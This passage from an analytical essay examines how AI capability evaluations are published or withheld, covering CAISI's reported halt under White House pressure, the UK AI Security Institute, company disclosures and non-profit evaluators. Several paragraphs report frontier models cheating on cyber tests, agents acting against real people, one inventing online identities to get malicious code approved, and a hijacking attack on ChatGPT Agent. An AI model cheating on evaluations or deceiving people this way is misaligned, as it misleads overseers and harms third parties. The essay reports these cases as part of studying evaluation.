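Political pressure can lead to findings being published as well as withheld. Lutnick used the 2025 report to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In the essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the AI developer Eric Hartford accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He pointed out that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models, and labelled his conclusions about motive as opinion.

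The administration had commercial reasons to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that by July 2026 the administration was debating whether to restrict these models, as American companies were increasingly switching to them because they were cheaper. This was ten months after CAISI's first DeepSeek report, so the debate is weak evidence of why CAISI wrote the report.

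The criticism is stronger against the choice of subject and Lutnick's presentation than against the measurements. The Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and CAISI issued no comparable reports on American ones. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. But in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks, which was unwelcome to anyone promoting American products. CAISI would probably have left that result out if it had been writing its findings to suit trade policy.

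The security comparisons are harder to interpret. In a later report on another Chinese model, CAISI ran the model on its own servers and tested American models with their developers' safeguards switched on. It warned that tests of the Chinese companies' own online services might give different results, especially on security. So the comparison is fair for a business that downloads a Chinese model and runs it unprotected, but less fair for someone who uses the company's website.

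### How many evaluations became public

The figure of 40 comes from NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's agreements with AI developers let it test models before and after release. By then it had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some on models that were still unreleased.

The two joint reports of 2024 are the only full public reports on models from companies with such agreements. Every evaluation report that CAISI has published under its own name is about a Chinese model. Besides the DeepSeek reports, these are NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025), *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

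| Published | Model | Developer | Compared with American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Behind the best on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Behind the leading models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Similar to a model six months older |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Well behind the best on cyber tasks |

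*Source: NIST.*

The best estimate is therefore two public reports from more than 40 evaluations, or at most one in twenty. The announcement does not make clear whether the total includes tests from before the change of name. If it does not, the number of public reports would be zero. If CAISI also counted the three reports it had published on Chinese models by then, the number would rise to five, or about one in eight. That is unlikely, because the announcement was about tests under agreements with developers, and DeepSeek's models are free to download, so CAISI could test them without such an agreement.

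CAISI's reports on Chinese models include American models' scores for comparison, but readers cannot tell which American models CAISI tested and found worrying. By June 2026, CAISI had not published a full report on an American model since taking its new name a year earlier, so an order to stop publishing changed less than it might appear.

### The events of 2026 and the evidence for them

Much of what the public knows about CAISI's troubles comes from officials who would not give their names.

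| 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | New director out within days | Commerce official confirmed the change; unnamed sources gave the reason |
| 5 May | Agreements with three companies | Official announcement |
| By 9 June | Removal of that announcement | Unnamed sources |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | Signed order |
| By 9 June | Instruction to stop public reports | Unnamed sources |
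| 17 and 23 July | Two reports on Chinese models | The reports |
| 20 July | Next director's resignation | Department spokesperson |
| August | Testing framework finalised but not released | News reports |
| Autumn | Refusal to release documents about the framework | Letter from a White House office |
| October | Plan to put senior staff under White House officials | Unnamed White House official |
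| November | Staff reporting informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials |

#### The director who left within days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, and then dropped him. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House asked Burns to resign after realising he had worked for Anthropic. According to the department, Burns was still completing the hiring process when it selected Chris Fall instead (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

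Burns's recent job at a company whose models CAISI tests could be a conflict of interest. But his career was easy to check before he was hired, so concern about a conflict does not explain why the White House acted only afterward. Nothing connects his removal to an evaluation result, and he was not there long enough to publish one.

#### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. On 21 May, hours before the planned announcement, Trump had put off signing because he thought the order might hurt American companies competing with China.

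The order gives the leading role to other agencies. It directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models, as quoted in a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The same officials decide how capable a model must be before the process covers it. The NSA director decides when to share assessments with AI developers and researchers. CyberScoop reports that the May draft would have involved NIST in deciding which models to cover, but Budd's summary of the final order includes no such role for NIST.

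In Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said early testing made sense but called the process "opaque". He worried that an administration could use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. Jain had not seen the final text, and a voluntary review gives the government less power to block a model than a licence would. But his concern about secrecy is still valid, because a developer that disagreed with a classified score could not easily dispute it in public.

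#### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order (available from Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI continued to test models internally. No written instruction is public, and the White House neither confirmed nor denied the report in its reply to the newspaper.

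The same article reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's list of CAISI updates up to June omits the announcement, which fits the report, but it also omits the Kimi K2 evaluation, so the omission is weak evidence of removal. Copies of the announcement survive, and nobody has reported that the agreements ended.

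Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. Budd relied on the Journal's article, so his letter does not independently confirm the instruction. He argued that open findings help other researchers. He also defended CAISI as useful in competition with China, saying that its work on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

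#### Publication in July and a second resignation

CAISI then published two more reports. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July and was updated on 12 August. Either the reported halt never covered Chinese models or officials made exceptions for them. In the terms used for official statistics, this looks more like selective publication than a blanket halt, although the reports were selected by the developer's country and not, as far as anyone knows, by their results.

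Fall's resignation, after three months in the job, became public on 20 July, between the two releases. Commerce gave no public reason, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary. The May announcement had simply called him CAISI's director. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

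#### The unpublished testing framework

The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing leading AI models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. Unlike test results, the framework sets out how the government and companies will work together. Companies have to see at least part of it to participate, but until it is published, the public cannot judge whether an evaluation followed the agreed rules.

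The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined later, in a letter from Cairncross's office, to produce key documents about the framework. Some of those documents may contain sensitive security details, but the government could black out those passages and release the rest.

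#### White House supervision

In October a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA, the official said coordination problems with Commerce had made the move necessary. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, the White House's role began around April, when Burns left, well before the halt.

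By November the arrangement had apparently begun, at least informally. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, cites two former officials as saying that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISI.

AP also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress began asking why. The July reports show that it had not stopped completely. But on 24 November its web page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment under "News and Updates", and no evaluation is known to have followed the August update on Kimi K3.

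### Whether anyone altered a result

Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. So far, no former employee, company or outside researcher has publicly identified a changed score.

CAISI's full July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), reprints results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight benchmarks that also appeared in the May report. All sixteen figures match when rounded to whole percentages. CAISI probably reused the same test runs, so the match shows that nobody changed these scores after the reported halt, but it does not confirm that they were right.

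The July findings also do not read like propaganda. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model whose weights anyone could download. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried on it succeeded. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of an Anthropic model released only four months earlier.

Outsiders can download a model such as GLM-5.2 and run the public benchmarks themselves, so they could discover a badly wrong score. They cannot check results from CAISI's private benchmarks or from models that companies have not released. The lack of a reported alteration is therefore reassuring about the public reports on Chinese models, but it is almost no evidence about the evaluations that only the government and the companies have seen.

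### Why officials may have stopped the reports

The most respectable explanation is concern about dangerous information. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials because it could carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed report on such a model might help criminals.

But the July reports make it hard to believe that officials considered all cyber results too dangerous to publish. In one benchmark, models try to build working attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. CAISI reported that Mythos Preview earned 57 percent of the available marks, GPT-5.5 earned 41 percent and GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent. In the joint report, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If CAISI could publish those scores after the instruction, it could probably have published similar ones for American models. Security concerns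 could still justify withholding methods, or anything about unreleased models.

Rivalry between agencies explains the timing better. The instruction came within days of an order that gave a central role to the NSA and the Treasury. A national security memo from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. The Journal's sources said some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation, while others resented a new group doing CAISI's job. These sources may have been on the losing side of the dispute. The Commerce official who said Lutnick had invited in the White House may also have wanted to present a loss of control as the secretary's own choice.

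The administration's feud with Anthropic, which probably contributed to Burns's removal, continued into the summer. Tom's Hardware reports that in June Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 model, citing a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor, known flaws. It disabled the model for everyone because it could not block only foreign nationals.

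However, the feud doesn't explain the halt well. A ban on all public reports affects every developer, and the withdrawn announcement concerned three of Anthropic's competitors. CAISI also published Mythos Preview's scores in July, when it scored highest of the five models shown on five of the nine benchmarks. Officials who wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to allow those scores to be published.

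Several facts are consistent with the government controlling the message. It published reports that showed Chinese models trailing, but not evaluations of American models, the testing framework or the documents about it. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, had warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, and a public report of a dangerous American model would strengthen calls for more testing. But the pattern also has an innocent explanation. The Action Plan told CAISI to publish on Chinese models, and American companies share unreleased models in confidence.

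Rivalry is the best-supported explanation for the June instruction, though almost all the evidence for it comes from one newspaper article. Control of the message better explains the wider secrecy, but the case for it would be much stronger if it emerged that a finished, unclassified report on an American model had been ready for release. A dated list of CAISI's evaluations, without their results, would help test these explanations and would reveal little that attackers could use.

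### The case for closeness to the White House

CAISI was weak before the White House took a greater interest in it. Its budget is $10 million a year. That is about one seventieth of what the Bureau of Labor Statistics received in fiscal 2025 and, according to AP, about an eighth of the budget of CAISI's British counterpart. Some people told AP that moving CAISI closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

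Influence matters because CAISI depends on companies' cooperation: no law requires them to give it their models, and CAISI can only recommend changes. A developer may be more willing to delay a release if the person asking has the president's support. Closer ties could also give testers classified knowledge about real cyberattacks. CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies join its evaluations. A former federal official told CyberScoop that earlier government testing had involved a lot of "hand holding" by the companies, and that agencies now felt ready to examine models on their own.

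An agency can also stay independent while in contact with the White House. The president's economic advisers see the jobs report the day before its release, but they cannot change or block it. CAISI has no such protection. Its leaders could brief Cairncross on every result and remain independent if someone other than him decided what to publish. If they need his permission to publish, they are independent only as long as he chooses not to interfere.

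The promised benefits have also been slow to appear. By November nobody had reported a larger budget or a permanent director, and CAISI had lost staff. OpenAI had publicly asked for CAISI to receive more resources and responsibilities, which shows that civilian testers could win a company's trust without White House supervision. But OpenAI has its own interests, and may prefer a voluntary partner at Commerce to NSA reviewers who might advise against a release.

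### The Pentagon's weapons-test reports

The Pentagon gave a similar security reason in 2026 when its independent weapons-testing office removed all public reports from its website. The office, called the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, examines whether new weapons work and are safe. According to Military Times, readers now need a Defense Department access card to open its reports, including some that had been public for years. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses.

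That security argument has some force, but it is stronger for new reports than for old ones. A single report might reveal little, while software that compares hundreds could find a flaw shared by several weapons. But adversaries had years to copy the old reports, so removing them mainly inconveniences Congress's outside advisers, journalists and taxpayers.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the department's testing office, which lost about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget. The department later proposed a $1.5 trillion budget for 2027. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending, called that sequence "suspicious". In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office warned that the drive to field new weapons would outpace the testing office's ability to catch problems before the weapons reached troops.

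The Pentagon's removal of reports was broader than the halt at CAISI, because it covered every report, whatever the weapon or result. It was also easier to notice, since anyone who had used the website could tell the reports were gone, whereas the halt at CAISI became known through a newspaper's unnamed sources.

The law requires the weapons testers to post online the annual reports they send to Congress, so Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross could cite that duty when they demanded an explanation by 26 August. Budd had no similar rule to cite for CAISI and could only ask the White House to let it publish.

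## Comparing evaluators: who else publishes AI capability figures

The reported halt at CAISI would matter less if other evaluators could publish the same findings, as Cavallo did when he used online prices to estimate Argentina's inflation independently. They can partly do this, because anyone can check a government's claims about a model on sale if the test tasks are public. But outsiders need a company's permission to test an unreleased model, and in September 2026 the US government asked two companies to withhold that permission from Britain's testers.

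| Evaluator | Who grants access to models | Who pays | Who can delay or block publication | What it risks by giving offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | AI companies, voluntarily | UK government | Ministers | Its remit, budget or early access |
| AI companies | They own the models | The companies | Their managers | Sales, lawsuits, regulation |
| METR and Epoch AI | Companies, for unreleased models | Mostly donors | Companies, if a contract allows it | Early access or funding |
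| International AI Safety Report | Does no testing | UK government | Its chair and experts control the content | Governments' endorsement |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the institute, known as AISI, in 2023. DSIT, the science ministry it then belonged to, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30 (DSIT 2025). That will buy less each year as prices rise, but it is still far more than CAISI receives.

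AISI is part of a government department and has no law protecting its independence, so ministers can change its remit. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, did so in February 2025, when he replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work would not change. He openly chose which subjects it studied, and nothing suggests he was reacting to a particular result.

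The institute has since moved closer to the prime minister. Andy Burnham dissolved DSIT when he took office in July 2026 and put AISI in the Cabinet Office, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had already become the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025 (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). In September 2026 she became AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

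These ties resemble the ones that worry CAISI's critics, yet AISI has published more since the move. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted only two detailed AISI evaluations of named models, both produced with its American counterpart in 2024, alongside anonymised results for 22 models. In 2026 AISI named the models in studies of cyberattacks and of cheating in tests. In August it also disclosed an embarrassing failure of its own. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test, and one had invented online identities to get a human to approve malicious code, The Indian Express reported. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of them around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

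Ministers have also used AISI's findings. In April 2026 they cited its tests of an earlier Mythos model in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). On 30 November Burnham had AISI publish a letter it had written to him the day before, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that AISI said in the letter there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham was then seeking an international agreement on AI, and the letter helped him argue for one. It is unknown whether he would have had a reassuring letter published as quickly.

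Parliament can question AISI but has sometimes had to wait. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI took almost two months to answer a meeting request and then offered a date when members were away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

### The dispute over British access

AISI depends on foreign companies for the models it tests. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Byrne's committee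 that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had the model.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, was one of the officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. A senior American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first and had followed this policy "with every new frontier model". AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release weeks earlier, so either American testers had already examined that model or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

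A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately replied, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government said it was still working closely with the US and both companies. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US had reversed the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)).

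The same month, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to the Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

The American reason was plausible, since a few weeks' head start would let the US fix flaws in its own networks. But the request shows that AISI is a less independent check than Cavallo was, because a foreign government can cut off its access to models. One White House office was apparently able to restrict what CAISI published and, for a time, which models AISI could access.

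It is less clear that AISI suffered for offending a company. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about a month after AISI described Mythos 5's misconduct, which could look like retaliation, but the restriction covered everyone outside the US. OpenAI still gave AISI GPT-6 Astra, even though AISI had also named an OpenAI model.

### What companies publish about their own models

A company can test its own model before anyone else and knows more about it than any outsider. It usually reports the results in a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks and the tests behind those claims. The company pays for the tests, chooses them and decides when to publish. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental.

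California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false statements about those risks, but it does not specify which tests to run, so a company could comply by honestly reporting the results of weak tests.

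Companies can also reveal what government testers found, because the testers usually tell them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) disclosed that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites.

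If CAISI stays silent, statements like this may be the only public account of its work on American models. They are selective, because a company has much less reason to publicise a finding that might delay a launch than one it can present as a success for voluntary cooperation, as OpenAI did with these flaws. Companies may not be able to disclose classified results at all.

### Non-profit evaluators

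METR, a research organisation in California, is best known for estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models. Some of its early access to models has come with conditions. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report, and that no other report on its website had needed such approval. There is no sign that OpenAI removed a finding, but the requirement gave it the power to block the report.

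AP points out that companies can restrict outside evaluators' access or stop using them. An evaluator that loses early access can still test a model once it is on sale, but its findings come too late to affect the release.

Epoch AI, another non-profit, runs benchmarks and combines results into an index of AI capabilities. In December 2024 it disclosed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had just announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the benchmark. Some mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. Epoch admitted it should have been more open and said its contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of o3's announcement. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

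Epoch later published a lower score for o3 than OpenAI, its funder, had announced. OpenAI had reported about 25 percent, but the version released in April 2025 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better tools or a different set of problems. OpenAI had also changed the model between the announcement and the release. Any of these differences could have produced the gap without anyone making up a number.

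Non-profits have the most freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can download. SaferAI, for instance, evaluated the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model was only months behind American rivals in ability but far behind in safety.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises published research, so it can draw attention to findings but cannot replace missing ones. The British government commissioned it, and AISI houses its secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over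 its content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

The United States backed the first edition in 2025 but, as Bengio confirmed, declined to back the second, which the experts published anyway in February 2026. Losing Britain's money and staff would be a greater threat to the series than losing American support.

The US continued to cooperate on measurement despite the refusal. Days later, a ten-member network of government testers that includes the US published shared practices for automated evaluations (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026)). Common methods would make evaluators' results easier to compare. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the British and American testers use different methods.

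### One model, several results

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. CAISI and AISI both tested it, and DeepSeek published its own results.

| Evaluator | Tasks | Similar American model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reasoning and agent benchmarks it chose | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
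| AISI | 70 separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated attack on a company network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 7 months or more |

*Sources: the Council on Foreign Relations for DeepSeek, NIST for CAISI, The Decoder for AISI. The gaps for AISI's tests follow from the models' release dates.*

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was eight months behind the best models, but inferred from DeepSeek's own benchmark scores that the gap was about two months. DeepSeek itself wrote that it trailed by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, so its claim was closer to CAISI's estimate than CAISI's comparison implied.

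Subject matter explains some of the difference. CAISI covered mathematics, science, software engineering and abstract reasoning as well as cyberattacks, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only cyber skills. Within AISI's study, the gap was wider on the network attack than on the separate tasks. The network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A model may be able to carry out every technique the attack requires and still fail to follow its plan. AISI treats the network attack result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios.

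Tools and token allowances differed too. CAISI ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and a standard agent program, which lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. It capped its hardest cyber benchmark at one million tokens per task, weighted by type (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes). AISI's network simulations allow runs of 100 million tokens, which is far more, although the two counts are not strictly comparable. AISI did not tune the models for its tests, so it may have slightly underestimated their capabilities.

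According to NIST, CAISI checked its set-up by repeating one of DeepSeek's own tests, a set of difficult science questions, and got the same result. CAISI took its agent program from Inspect, testing software that AISI created. This makes the two institutes' results easier to compare but less independent, since a fault in Inspect could affect both.

Chance also plays a part. For a model that tries each of n tasks once and solves a share p of them, the margin of error at the 95 percent level is roughly

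1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model solves half of 70 tasks, the margin of error is 12 percentage points either way. CAISI's combined score for V4 Pro is more precise, with a margin of 28 points either way on its own scale. The best American models gained about 460 points on that scale over the eight months in question, or nearly 60 a month, so the margin equals about two weeks of progress.

CAISI had the strongest political reason to make DeepSeek look weak, and its estimate of DeepSeek's lag was the highest in the table, but it is not an outlier. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

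### Why disagreement proves less than a price gap

Cavallo's comparison worked because both indices measured inflation, which has a natural unit. AI capability has no natural unit and no single correct set of tasks to measure it by. An evaluator that adds more mathematics to its tests, for example, will rank DeepSeek higher.

A model's score, unlike the price of milk, also depends on how hard the evaluator tries. If one evaluator reports a lower score than another for the same model, it may have stopped too early. A government could therefore hide a dangerous ability without changing any number, by giving the model a small budget and publishing the real score.

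High scores can mislead as well. AISI found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined sometimes cheated in cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for answers. They cheated in between 7.8 percent of runs (Mythos Preview) and 14.1 percent (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If every cheating run by GPT-5.4 had produced a correct answer, an evaluator that missed the cheating would have scored it 14 points higher than one that disqualified those runs. AISI says its monitor may have missed some cases. Cheating also badly compromised METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

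Evaluators also usually test a model once and then move on to its successor, so their errors do not compound the way errors in a false price index do.

A comparison across many models would be more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CAISI's scores for American models averaged five points below AISI's on the same tasks, a gap that different tools could explain. If its scores for Chinese models averaged 20 points below AISI's, the extra 15 points would need another explanation. That explanation might still be innocent, since an agent program may suit some companies' models better than others. Few models have gone through the same tasks at both institutes, so nobody can yet make this comparison properly.

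The best check on a published score is to repeat the test, which is possible when the model's weights and the tasks are both public. If a second team repeatedly got a very different score with the same settings, tampering or a serious mistake would be likely.

### What outsiders cannot test

| | Public tasks | Secret or classified tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Anyone can repeat the test | Outsiders can only try similar tasks |
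| Model on sale | Anyone can repeat it with the safeguards on | Outsiders can only try similar tasks |
| Unreleased model | Only the company and testers it admits | Only the testers who hold the tasks |

Outsiders may be unable to repeat an evaluator's test even when the model is on sale. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Most businesses could afford that, but they could not repeat the test, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and built the network itself.

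Readers must therefore rely on AISI to report its own mistakes, as it did in this case. An outsider could not have discovered from the headline result that a misconfigured router had given the models an easier start than AISI intended, that the network had no human defenders, or that AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation.

For an unreleased model, the company can check the government's scores by rerunning public tasks and object if one looks wrong, though it has more reason to dispute damaging results than flattering ones. It may be unable to check results on classified tasks, because it has the model but not the questions. In other cases, the company has evidence that outside evaluators lack. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by reviewing its records of more than 141,000 cyber test runs, and no government or non-profit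 could have found them by testing the model from outside.

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can check some of the claims made about it, much as statisticians later use insurance records to correct the jobs figures. This check is weaker than the one on jobs because the company may change the model before selling it, as OpenAI did with o3. If the company never releases the model, or sells it only to selected customers, outsiders may never be able to check the claims.

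## Models: what to infer from figures that may be altered or withheld

Readers who know roughly how far off a figure is can correct it, as many Argentines did by adding about ten percentage points to official inflation. A missing figure is harder to interpret. It may mean bad news, depending on whether a result exists, whether its holder was free to publish it, and what the holder wanted people to believe. Incident counts are similarly ambiguous, because a low count can mean few incidents or few reports.

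### When silence is bad news

The basic argument comes from economists' work on sellers who know more than buyers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave the label vague or blank but may not lie. A buyer who sees a blank label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he discloses the true number.

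*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misstate them. Buyers assume the worst about anything he leaves out, so his best strategy is to reveal everything. Milgrom points out that this works only if buyers can detect that he is withholding something, which in effect means they must be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know".

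Outsiders often can't do this with AI tests, because they don't know which tests took place. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied the equivalent problem in companies, whose managers may have private information about the firm's value. Managers publish good news and withhold bad news, and investors cannot tell those withholding bad news from those who have no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also found that this uncertainty leads to partial disclosure.

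A simple version shows how much a publisher can hide. Suppose an agency's safety scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 (very dangerous) to 100 (safe). Readers believe that a score exists with probability q, and the agency wants them to think the model is safe. It will publish only scores above

cutoff = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

A score at the cutoff equals what readers would guess if the agency published nothing, so publishing it makes no difference. If q is 50 percent, the agency hides scores below 41. At 90 percent it hides those below 24, and at 99 percent those below 9. Even a slight doubt about whether a test took place therefore lets the agency hide its worst scores.

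Jung and Kwon note that if investors learn of bad news elsewhere, managers may release information showing that things are less bad than feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it. Similarly, an AI agency that published a finished evaluation the day after an outsider reported a danger would reveal that it had been withholding the evaluation.

### Selective publication and a blanket halt

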